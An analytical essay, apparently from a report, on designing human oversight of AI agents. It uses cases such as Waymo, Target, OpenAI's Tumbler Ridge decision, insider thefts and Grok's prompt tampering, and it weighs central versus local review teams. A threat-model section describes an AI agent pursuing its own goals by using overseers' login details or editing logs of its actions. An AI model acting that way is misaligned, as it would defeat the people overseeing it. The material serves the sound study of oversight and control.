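Waymo responded mainly by having its cars ask fewer questions. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also sets off an internal alert. This approach seems sensible, because extra staff would sit idle on most days. But people then check fewer decisions, so the fix relies on the cars being good at crossing dark intersections. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam in the city. ABC7 San Francisco's *San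 Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for tougher state rules. It is unclear whether slow answers from remote staff contributed to that jam.

Unlike most AI oversight, remote assistance begins when a car requests help. Waymo's remote staff don't watch the cars, and an AI agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't send a request. But companies that make agents wait for approval must also decide what happens when nobody answers. If the agents keep waiting, a busy team can delay everyone's payroll, but if they proceed after ten minutes, actions will go ahead unreviewed when reviewers are busiest.

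### Skills and powers that few people have

A team of ten can still depend on one or two of its members. Suppose only two of the company's reviewers would recognize an attack hidden in an invoice, and each is away on 15% of working days. If their absences are independent, both are away on about 2% of working days, compared with 15% if the company relied on one person. In practice, people tend to take the same holidays, so both would probably be away more often than that, and an attacker may well time the attack for a holiday such as Christmas.

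Nights and weekends leave a much larger gap. Two people who each work 40 hours a week without overlapping cover 80 of the week's 168 hours, while AI agents can run for all 168. Keeping one person with this skill on duty at all times takes 168/40 = 4.2 full-time employees before holidays, so the company needs at least five. A ten-person team is unlikely to have five people with the same rare skill.

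Waymo's letter describes some protection against this kind of failure. Its remote staff work at four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if one site goes down, the others automatically take over its work. But the most complex events, such as collisions, go to a smaller team of senior staff, all in the United States. Having several sites helps during a local power cut, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can handle these events.

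Formal powers can be even scarcer than skills. If only the head of oversight may stop the payroll agent, and the head is on a long flight, ten reviewers can see the agent overpaying staff but not stop it. Naming a deputy is easy, but replacing a specialist's knowledge takes longer. Specialists do resign; David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, did so in 2026.

Local reviewers are also single points of failure, since each department then depends entirely on one person. But when the purchasing reviewer is away, only purchasing loses oversight. If just one person in the whole organization can stop agents, no department can stop one while that person is away.

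### When every warning leads to the same decision

Suppose the payroll agent starts sending salaries to the wrong accounts. There is a 0.9 chance that somebody notices, a 0.8 chance that this person then escalates the problem, and a 0.7 chance that whoever is in charge makes the right decision. All three steps have to succeed, so

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Each step is fairly reliable, but half of all problems still get past the team.

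A second route might help, such as a hotline for staff alongside the software's alerts. If the two routes are fully independent, each with its own decision-maker who can stop the agent, the safeguard fails only when both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.504)^2 = 0.754

But if both routes lead to the same decision-maker, the hotline only makes it more likely that a warning arrives. Each route has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of delivering a warning, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − 0.72)^2 = 0.922. The decision still has a 0.7 chance of being right, so the overall chance of success is 0.922 × 0.7 = 0.645.

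| Number of routes | Each with its own decision | All with the same final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

If one person makes the final decision and is right 70% of the time, adding hotlines and dashboards cannot raise the success rate above 70%. Improving the decision is often a better use of money. If that person were right 90% of the time, a single route would succeed in 65% of cases, the same as two routes at the original 70% accuracy.

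The probabilities are invented, and full independence is rare. Two decision-makers who have read the same guidance will often be wrong about the same cases, so a second decision would probably bring the total to between 65% and 75%. Independent decisions also produce more false alarms. If one person wrongly intervenes in 5% of harmless cases, there are 50 needless interventions in every 1,000, and about 98 if two people can each intervene alone. The extra interventions may matter little when each one pauses an agent for ten minutes, but they matter much more when each one sends the police to somebody's home.

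### Target's unanswered alarms

In late 2013, hackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), Target's FireEye detection software raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed the program that would send the data out. The first alert came on November 30, two days before any data left. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The security team didn't react to the FireEye alerts, and Target learned of the theft only when the US Department of Justice notified it on December 12.

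The Senate staff account relied on press reports, but Target confirmed the central point. According to the Star Tribune, Target's finance chief told senators that the security operations centre had received signs of the intrusion and that security officials had evaluated them. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes a spokeswoman as saying the team had decided that the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up". So at least some of the activity was noticed and escalated, and the failure was the decision not to follow up immediately. Two separate products had detected trouble on one server, which is close to the case of two routes that lead to the same decision.

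The team may have had too many alerts to take each one seriously. The FireEye alerts carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate report suggests that staff might have taken them for false alarms if the system raised alarms often. If so, the bad decision was partly a capacity problem. The public evidence doesn't show how many alerts the team received or how long anyone spent on the FireEye ones.

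Target's FireEye software could delete suspicious programs without waiting for a human decision, but the security team had switched this function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports experts' view that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook harmless data for an attack and could halt a company's email and web traffic. Relying on a single human decision to avoid these false alarms was reasonable for each customer, but it left Target with no backup when that decision was wrong.

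The Target breach is better evidence for giving a specialist team a second opinion than for doing without the team. It doesn't show that Target should have spread the work among its stores, because a store manager would have had little chance of spotting malicious software on a cash register, let alone on a server elsewhere.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

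In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but didn't find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. O'Leary also stresses the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. OpenAI had another reason for limiting referrals, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm representing victims' families, which was that reporting people too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

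The families' lawyers give a different account of who decided. Edelson says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, that some of them wanted to call the police, and that company leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). New lawsuits in September 2026 went further, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision or that investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report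 to him, and denied that political or public relations factors played any role. No court has decided which account is right.

In both versions, the warning reached OpenAI's staff, and then a single company decision kept it from the police. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers applied a rule that was too strict, and a better rule would help. The company has since loosened the rule because a user may plan violence without mentioning a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary says OpenAI would report the same account today. If the lawsuits are right, the investigators judged the case correctly but someone with more authority overruled them, so they would have needed the power to call the police themselves.

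That power would also have led to more mistaken reports. To judge whether the 2025 threshold was unreasonable, one would need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming but were not followed by violence. The conversations themselves would also help, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It is hard to say what a careful reviewer should have concluded in June 2025, even though the decision is easy to call wrong after eight deaths.

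OpenAI also missed a later chance to act, because its system for catching banned users failed to detect a second account the killer had opened. OpenAI found that account only after the killer's name became public. The referral decision was therefore not the only weak point, since no decision-maker can act on an account that nobody has noticed.

### Powers without a named owner

At Target and OpenAI, somebody at least clearly had the authority to act. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is also clear at AI laboratories that use their own coding agents. These agents can change a laboratory's software and possibly the systems that train and test future models, so it matters who can stop them.

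They applied three methods from safety engineering to an imaginary typical laboratory, based on companies' published safety frameworks, current laws and research papers. STECA treats such documents like the early design of a machine. For every action meant to keep the system safe, the analyst asks who performs it, what information that person receives and how the people involved coordinate. STPA maps who gives orders to whom and looks for ways an order could cause harm, for example by coming too late. FRAM looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a serious problem without anything breaking.

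STECA produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. In particular, the documents name no owner for four control actions:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

California law already requires large developers to prepare the risk assessments and summaries. The documents name someone who can expand a model's use by allowing temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but they don't name anyone who can reduce it.

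Carlucci and colleagues studied only public documents, and they point out that all of these jobs may have owners whom the companies haven't disclosed. They also note that other analysts might have drawn the boundaries differently and found different gaps. Their findings therefore leave open whether a laboratory could stop its agents, but they do show that outsiders can't tell whether the power to pause a model belongs to one person, several people or nobody. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and giving several people separate stopping powers only makes sense once it is clear who has them now.

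The STPA analysis considers an order to shut down an agent that arrives after the agent has already done damage. The people in charge may have known what to do but taken too long to get approval, or the warning may have reached them late. These two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. In the power cut that disrupted Waymo's service, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, and Waymo's filing doesn't separate the time spent noticing the problem from the time spent deciding what to do. Waymo's new internal alert would reduce only the time needed to notice a problem.

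Using FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues found that a great deal depends on one decision, a reviewer's choice to accept or reject an agent's work before it enters the laboratory's software. The developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and monitoring results all feed into that decision. But monitoring often happens after the agent has finished, so its results may come too late to affect the decision. The reviewer also tends to read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and so may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

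The rules can also become a single point of failure. Developers work under the same set of policies that limits what agents may do and that reviewers and monitors use to decide what to look for. If the people who maintain these policies gradually allow more exceptions, because everyone is busy and nothing has gone wrong, all of these checks weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues could not test whether this is happening because they had no internal records. A laboratory could find out by counting its exceptions and checking how long each has been in force.

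## Insider threat inside the oversight team

An oversight team can also fail because one of its members deliberately undermines it. The purchasing reviewer might take money from a supplier to let inflated payments pass, or somebody in the central team might switch off payroll's alerts just before a theft. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It argues that insiders are better placed than outsiders to do harm because the organization trusts them, they have legitimate access to valuable things, they understand its security, and they may have authority over other people.

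Overseers often have all of these advantages. A reviewer has to see what the AI agents are doing, so they may also see customers' records and staff salaries, and they know which actions raise an alert. If money goes missing, the company will probably ask the oversight team to investigate, so a dishonest reviewer may end up investigating their own crime. A dishonest accounts clerk might have the same access to payments but would have to guess which actions raise an alert.

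An overseer can also cause harm by choosing not to act. A reviewer who deliberately lets a bad payment through leaves the same record as a reviewer who made an honest mistake.

### A threat model of oversight

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) is about how somebody might attack the people overseeing an AI system, while most writing on human oversight is about whether overseers can catch the system's errors. Most of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and they analyse oversight the way security engineers analyse software. They draw a diagram of who exchanges information with whom, mark the points where crossing from one part to another brings more power, list what needs protection, and look for ways to attack it. In their diagram, overseers have more power than the AI system, which has more than its users, so an overseer's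 account is a more valuable target than a user's.

The model lists nine assets. Two are labelled physical assets: the overseers' login details and any personal data about users that overseers need to see. Three are standard in computer security: the confidentiality of information, the correctness of data and software, and the availability of the system. The last four are the conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues also adopted: power, knowledge, control over one's own actions and the right intentions. Including these conditions makes the model useful for thinking about insiders, because a bribe corrupts an overseer's intentions, while a threat takes away control from an overseer whose intentions are still good.

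Ditz and colleagues sort the attacks with STRIDE, a widely used checklist whose name comes from the initials of six classes of threat.

| Class | What it means for oversight |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody poses as an overseer |
| Tampering | Somebody secretly changes the AI system or its data, so overseers no longer understand how it behaves |
| Repudiation | Somebody does something forbidden and hides the evidence, as a bribed overseer could do by altering the logs |
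| Information disclosure | Somebody reads confidential material |
| Denial of service | Somebody makes the overseers' tools or network unusable |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker or the AI system gains powers that it shouldn't have |

The attacker could also be an AI agent that pursues its own goals. With enough access, it could use an overseer's login details or edit the logs of its own actions.

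The six general protections recommended in the model are intrusion detection, encryption, network traffic management, transparency about the system's components, training for overseers, and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system to find its weaknesses. Training is the main defense against bribery and coercion, together with rules on conflicts of interest and safe channels for reporting pressure. These measures should help an honest reviewer who is threatened, but they will do little to stop one who is willing to take a bribe.

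The list doesn't include a two-person rule, which requires two people to separately approve a sensitive action. Ditz and colleagues describe their list as a minimum and leave each organization to estimate how easy and damaging each attack would be. Without those estimates, a company can't use the model to decide whether to trust ten people or two hundred.

### Ten people or two hundred

Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to abuse their position, and that one person's corruption makes nobody else's more likely. Among n people, the chance that at least one is corrupt is

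1 − 0.99^n

If each person who can act alone has an independent 1% chance of being a malicious insider, the chance of having at least one is 9.6% with 10 such people and 87% with 200. Sagan warned of the same risk in guard forces, where a larger force is more likely to include a traitor.

Now suppose the team of ten adopts a two-person rule for actions such as switching off alerts. One corrupt member is no longer enough, so the chance of exactly one can be subtracted as well:

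1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 = 0.004

The risk falls to 0.4%, less than a twentieth of what it was. The same rule helps the group of 200 much less, because there is still a 60% chance that at least two of its members are corrupt, although they would have to find each other.

These figures, which make a small team look much safer, leave out how much damage each insider can do. In the hypothetical company, both arrangements have ten reviewers, so the chance that at least one is corrupt is 9.6% either way. A corrupt reviewer in purchasing can harm only purchasing, but a corrupt member of the central team can take alerts from all ten departments. The last column of the table gives the average number of departments exposed across many such companies.

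| Who can act | Chance that somebody can abuse the power | Departments then exposed | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 staff, each alone, in every department | 87% | 10 | 8.7 |
| 10 central reviewers, each alone | 9.6% | 10 | 0.96 |
| 10 reviewers, one in each department | 9.6% | usually 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 central reviewers, two approvals needed | 0.4% | 10 | 0.04 |

Centralizing therefore reduces insider risk when it takes powers away from people who had them. If the company moves its ten reviewers into one team and lets each act in every department, the average exposure becomes nearly ten times as large. In theory, a two-person rule more than offsets this increase.

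The 1% is an assumption, but the assumption that reviewers become corrupt independently matters even more, because a corrupt reviewer can recruit others. If a lone corrupt reviewer has a one-in-five chance of winning over a colleague, the chance of two corrupt reviewers rises from 0.4% to 2.3%. The average exposure is then 0.23 departments, more than twice as high as with separate reviewers. Whether the central team is safer therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to find an accomplice.

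Independence can also fail in a way that makes the 87% too high. If corruption spreads within groups, for example under one bad manager, 200 people are more likely to include either several corrupt members or none.

The two-person rule also takes time. Ten reviewers can make 60 checks an hour, but checking each of the company's 50 hourly alerts twice would take 100. The company could double-check fewer than ten alerts an hour, so it would have to reserve the rule for the most sensitive actions. I would make stopping an agent easier than restarting one, because a mistaken ten-minute stop usually does less harm than a delay while a reviewer looks for a colleague.

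Restarting the agent or muting its alerts could require approval from two people. They should be of similar rank, since a junior reviewer may find it hard to refuse a request from the head of oversight.

### Peter Williams and the leak inquiry

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. He admitted misusing his access to the company's secure network from about 2022 to 2025 and selling what he took to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He had sold eight components and admitted this cost the company $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for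 U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Williams also oversaw the company's search for the leak. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on court documents, reports that Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker was selling one of its components. Williams became general manager that month and supervised the investigator. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had gone online from a device meant to stay offline.

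Williams had "super user" access to the network, so he could view all its activity and logs, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He could therefore read the records that might have exposed his theft, and he was also in charge of the person investigating it. The company fired one of his subordinates, a developer who denies taking any tools. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for Williams's conduct.

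The FBI, which didn't answer to Williams, ran a separate investigation. He kept selling during it and delivered one tool only days before he met agents to discuss the case. In August 2025, agents confronted him with their evidence and he confessed.

Williams ran a business and didn't oversee AI, so his case is only partly comparable. But the head of a central oversight team could easily have the same broad access, authority over colleagues and control of any inquiry into a leak. A two-person rule for removing code from the network might have stopped Williams, unless the second person was a subordinate who felt unable to refuse.

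### Incident responders who joined the attackers

When criminals lock a company's data with ransomware and demand payment to release it, the company often hires specialists to investigate and negotiate. Three of these specialists were working with the criminals. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated ransoms at another firm, DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. They and a third man, Angelo Martino, attacked several American victims in 2023 with ransomware called BlackCat, and one victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

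Martino, another negotiator, also betrayed his employer's clients. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* describes how BlackCat's operators paid him for the confidential negotiating positions of five victims so they could demand as much as possible. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison. The clients had hired a specialist because they lacked the skills themselves, which also made it hard for them to notice that he was working against them. Departments that hand all their oversight to a central team would have a similar difficulty.

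The case also shows how unrealistic the independence assumption can be. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three particular people all are is one in a million. But the three men chose to work together, across two companies. Martin joined Martino's firm after the conspiracy had begun, although the Justice Department doesn't say that Martino arranged this. Requiring the second approval to come from a different firm would make collusion harder but wouldn't rule it out.

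Software can make accomplices less useful by choosing the second approver at random. If a corrupt reviewer in a team of ten has recruited one of the other nine, on average only one request in nine will reach the accomplice, and the rest will go to honest colleagues who may refuse and ask questions.

### Account tools at Meta and Twitter

Small groups of trusted specialists did the damage at Trenchant and in the ransomware cases, but at Meta the problem seems to have been that too many people could use an internal tool. According to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022), Meta fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors within a year, accusing them of improperly taking over user accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes. Some were contracted security guards with access to the tool, called "Oops", which was meant for helping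 users with account problems.

Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* adds that some staff allegedly took thousands of dollars from outsiders who wanted access to accounts. According to Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*, staff typically used Oops for friends, family and important people, and Meta told them to stop as its use grew. These are Meta's accusations, which the newspaper reported from internal documents and people familiar with the matter. If they are right, Meta could have lowered the risk by withdrawing the tool from people who didn't need it for their jobs, such as guards.

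In July 2020, attackers took over prominent Twitter accounts without needing a corrupt employee and used them for a cryptocurrency scam. Claims Journal (2020) reports that Twitter said the hackers had duped employees, and that they phoned at least one while seeking access to the company's internal support tools. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites two former employees who said that over a thousand staff and contractors had been able to use tools that could hand control of an account to somebody else. The attackers accessed the private messages of 36 users and could also see details such as email addresses and phone numbers, according to ITPro's *More than 1,000 Twitter employees had the security access needed to aid*.

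The insider calculation also applies to deception if the percentage is each person's chance of being fooled. If that chance is 0.1%, the chance that at least one person is fooled is 63% among a thousand people and 1% among ten. A two-person rule would force attackers to fool a second employee, but the two chances aren't independent, because a story that convinced one employee might well convince another.

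Twitter's arrangement also resembled the worst row of the table, because many people had the tools and each could reach many accounts. Spreading access across many people limits the damage one insider can do only if each person can reach just a small part of the system.

### The change to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations on the social network X. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all its answers. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already required a review of such changes but said this process "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports.

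Outsiders have only xAI's word that an unauthorized employee changed the prompt. The company didn't say who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* notes that xAI had similarly blamed a former OpenAI employee for another prompt change in February 2025.

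xAI then announced three controls, which IT-Online lists. The company would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, publish its prompts so that anyone could read and comment on them, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. The extra checks amount to a stricter two-person rule. Publishing the prompts also lets people who don't work for xAI look for suspicious changes, which is useful because an insider can't recruit or pressure all of them.

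Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and Nazi references. This time xAI blamed an update to other code that affected the chatbot, not a rogue employee (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). Controls on who may edit the prompt wouldn't necessarily stop a bad update that the company had approved. American lawmakers wrote to xAI that month to ask which of the promised checks it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

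After the July failure, the programmer Simon Willison found that a line xAI partly blamed for the posts was missing from the history of its published prompts. Willison recommended publishing every new prompt automatically, because xAI was publishing them by hand. Outside readers can't spot unpublished changes. Still, xAI continued to publish its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly released the full prompts for Grok's products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

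### Vetting, logs and who reads them

Background checks before hiring should help most when the team is small. If vetting halves each person's chance of being corrupt from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one corrupt member falls from 9.6% to 4.9% in a team of ten, but only from 87% to 63% in a team of 200. With a two-person rule, the risk for the team of ten falls from 0.4% to 0.1%. A company can also afford to vet ten people much more carefully than 200.

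It is uncertain how well vetting works. Martin and Mercer write that many established personnel security practices rest on limited evidence. Williams would probably have looked like an excellent candidate, since he had worked for an Australian intelligence agency and served in the air force reserves. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, and he contacted the Russian broker six years later, so a check at hiring could not have found the crime.

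Later checks might detect changes in a person's life. Williams told the court about years of depression, burnout and financial pressure, though he acknowledged that depression and burnout hadn't caused his crimes. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the period and wanted a more luxurious life. Most people with depression or money worries never steal anything, and they will be less likely to ask for help if their company treats them as suspects. Offering them support and a lighter workload seems wiser.

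Logs can show what somebody did after passing the checks, but they identify only the account that person used. The Justice Department says that Maxwell Schultz, a contractor who attacked a former employer's network after being fired, used another employee's account to disguise the intrusion, and that investigators looked at that account first. A log is also of little use if the people it describes can edit it, so the software should send a copy to a place where the oversight team can read it but not change it.

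Someone outside the team then has to read it. In the hypothetical company, internal auditors could recheck a random tenth of the alerts that reviewers clear. A reviewer who corruptly passes one payment would have a 10% chance of having it rechecked, while one who passes twenty would have an 88% chance of having at least one rechecked. If the central team did the rechecks, it would add 5 checks an hour to the usual 50 and raise the average wait from about 3 minutes to about 9. Using auditors would avoid that delay, and a corrupt reviewer would have less opportunity to befriend them.

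The auditors and the oversight team can watch each other, which avoids an endless chain of watchers. The team can see when auditors open its records, and the auditors can see how the team uses its powers. A thief would then need an accomplice in the other group, or help from a leader with authority over both. When an incident might involve the oversight team, someone outside it should run the inquiry. The Today's General Counsel article *L3Harris Trade Secrets Case Advances After Former Executive Pleads Guilty* draws the same lesson from the Williams case, and also advises companies to preserve their access records.

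Extra readers can also leak what they read. If five auditors see the same customer data as the ten reviewers, the chance that at least one person with access is corrupt rises from 9.6% to 14%. The company can limit this risk by hiding customers' names and bank details from the auditors until they have a reason to look at them in a particular case.

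## How the deploying organization can capture its overseers

Capture is the bending of overseers' judgment or power toward the interests of those they oversee. It usually works through ordinary management and doesn't require bribery. In the hypothetical company, the head of sales might complain every week that reviewers are holding up orders, until the head of oversight tells the reviewers to let small discounts pass unchecked. Capture is much harder to prove than theft because nobody has broken a rule, and the head of oversight may sincerely think the change is reasonable and may even be right.

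Leaders can pressure overseers because they decide whom overseers report to, what money and promotions overseers get, what they can see, whether their decisions stand and whether they keep their jobs. Leaders need all of these powers to run a company, so using one isn't by itself evidence of capture.

Suppose the company's leaders want reviewers to stop holding up a risky kind of payment. If the head of oversight has a 30% chance of giving in, there is a 30% chance that all ten departments lose the safeguard. If each department instead has its own reviewer, who independently has a 30% chance of giving in, the chance that all ten lose it is only about six in a million. The average number of departments that lose it is three in both cases.

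A lone reviewer probably finds it harder to refuse, so the table also shows what happens if each has a 60% chance of giving in.

| Arrangement | Chance of giving in | Average number of departments unprotected | Chance that all ten are unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team, one head | 30% | 3 | 30% |
| Ten separate reviewers, equally firm | 30% each | 3 | 0.0006% |
| Ten separate reviewers, easier to pressure | 60% each | 6 | 0.6% |
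| The same ten, who all react alike | 60% together | 6 | 60% |

The better arrangement therefore depends on the type of harm. If each unprotected department loses money, a central team that resists pressure is better than ten reviewers who are easily intimidated. But ten reviewers are far safer when one honest overseer could expose the whole problem, as long as they don't all give in to the chief executive for the same reason.

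### Reporting lines

A chief executive can put a whole central team under a new boss with a single reorganization. That is harder to do with ten reviewers who report to ten department heads. But each of those reviewers already reports to someone who wants the agent to keep working, so a central team is more independent at the start, although it can lose that independence faster.

Google made such a change in 2026, when it decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, which runs its lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their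 independence. Google's reason was that its responsibility teams could better shape safety across its models and products if they were closer together.

The accounts of the move and the objections come from reporting based on an internal email. The fear that lobbyists will influence safety tests is an inference, and no one has produced a test result that changed because of the move. The fear is reasonable because a bad result on biological weapons would be awkward for colleagues who are trying to persuade governments that Google's models are safe. But DeepMind, which wants to release the models it builds, also has a conflict of interest, so the team has partly exchanged one conflict for another.

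In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, into the compliance unit of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google described this as "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", while some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than consumers. The team still carried out over 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to OODA Loop. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, though a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form.

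Later in 2024, Google moved other responsibility teams from its research division into DeepMind. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that these teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google has argued both for putting safety staff beside the developers and for putting them beside one another. Both arrangements have benefits, so the stated reasons alone can't show which reporting line is safer.

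In July 2026, OpenAI chose to bring its safety teams closer to development. They now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), whose title became vice president of research and safety. In a memo Zeff obtained for WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also told WIRED that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

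This argument is plausible, since safety staff who work beside the developers can get a model changed more easily. But safety staff who want a delay must now convince someone who is also responsible for research progress. Glaese's background in alignment may make that easier. According to Stan, OpenAI has now placed its safety organization under a research lead twice in less than two years. Critics may see a pattern of safety giving way to product launches, but Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* concedes that there is no direct evidence for that motive.

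### Budgets and careers

Leaders can weaken an oversight team without disputing any of its decisions. If the hypothetical company cuts its central team from ten reviewers to eight, the remaining reviewers can clear 48 alerts an hour while 50 arrive. The backlog grows by 16 alerts each eight-hour day and reaches 320 after twenty working days, which is nearly seven hours of work for the whole team. The head of oversight will probably respond by raising fewer alerts, which will look like the head's own choice.

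With one reviewer per department, the same cut leaves two departments with no reviewer and the other eight unaffected. That is worse for those two, but their staff will notice a missing reviewer sooner than a slowly growing queue. However, a department head who is short of people can easily give the local reviewer other work. A central team with its own budget and a senior leader to defend it is better protected against this gradual loss.

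Promotions and pay can also weaken an overseer's independence. A purchasing reviewer who hopes to become head of purchasing has little reason to annoy the current one. A central team can offer its own career path, but that path ends if the company disbands the team. OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. At Google, some members of the responsibility team asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and the company refused. Google may have wanted to keep a useful team together, but these specialists still had little control over whose interests would shape their next promotion.

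Owning shares in the company puts a less visible pressure on overseers. Axios notes that OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public, and an employee who owns shares could lose money by delaying an important release. A company could pay a small oversight team entirely in cash, but this would be much harder to arrange for hundreds of frontline staff who also watch AI as part of their jobs.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved judgments about risk closer to the people whose careers depend on launching products. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), software would handle up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. Human reviewers previously examined most new features before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate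 decision from an AI system, along with any conditions the team must meet. Human review is no longer the default, but it still happens in some cases, such as when the product team asks for it.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complicated issues. The documents suggested that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them largely on how fast they launch products. If Krieger is right, product teams will tend to describe their features as low-risk without being told to. Showing whether this has happened would require comparing harmful launches before and after the change.

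### Access to information

Overseers can miss a problem because they lack access to it, even if nobody has persuaded them to ignore it. Google's staff worried about this as well as about independence, because a safety team outside DeepMind may see less of what the Gemini developers are building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a concern that the team would become worse at finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. This was a prediction, since the team had lost no access that outsiders know of.

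A central team is vulnerable to capture because it usually sees work secondhand. If the purchasing department stops sending its agent's full logs, the central reviewers may get only a summary written by purchasing. A local reviewer works in the department and hears people complain about the agent. To hide a company-wide problem from ten local reviewers, leaders would have to hide it in ten separate offices.

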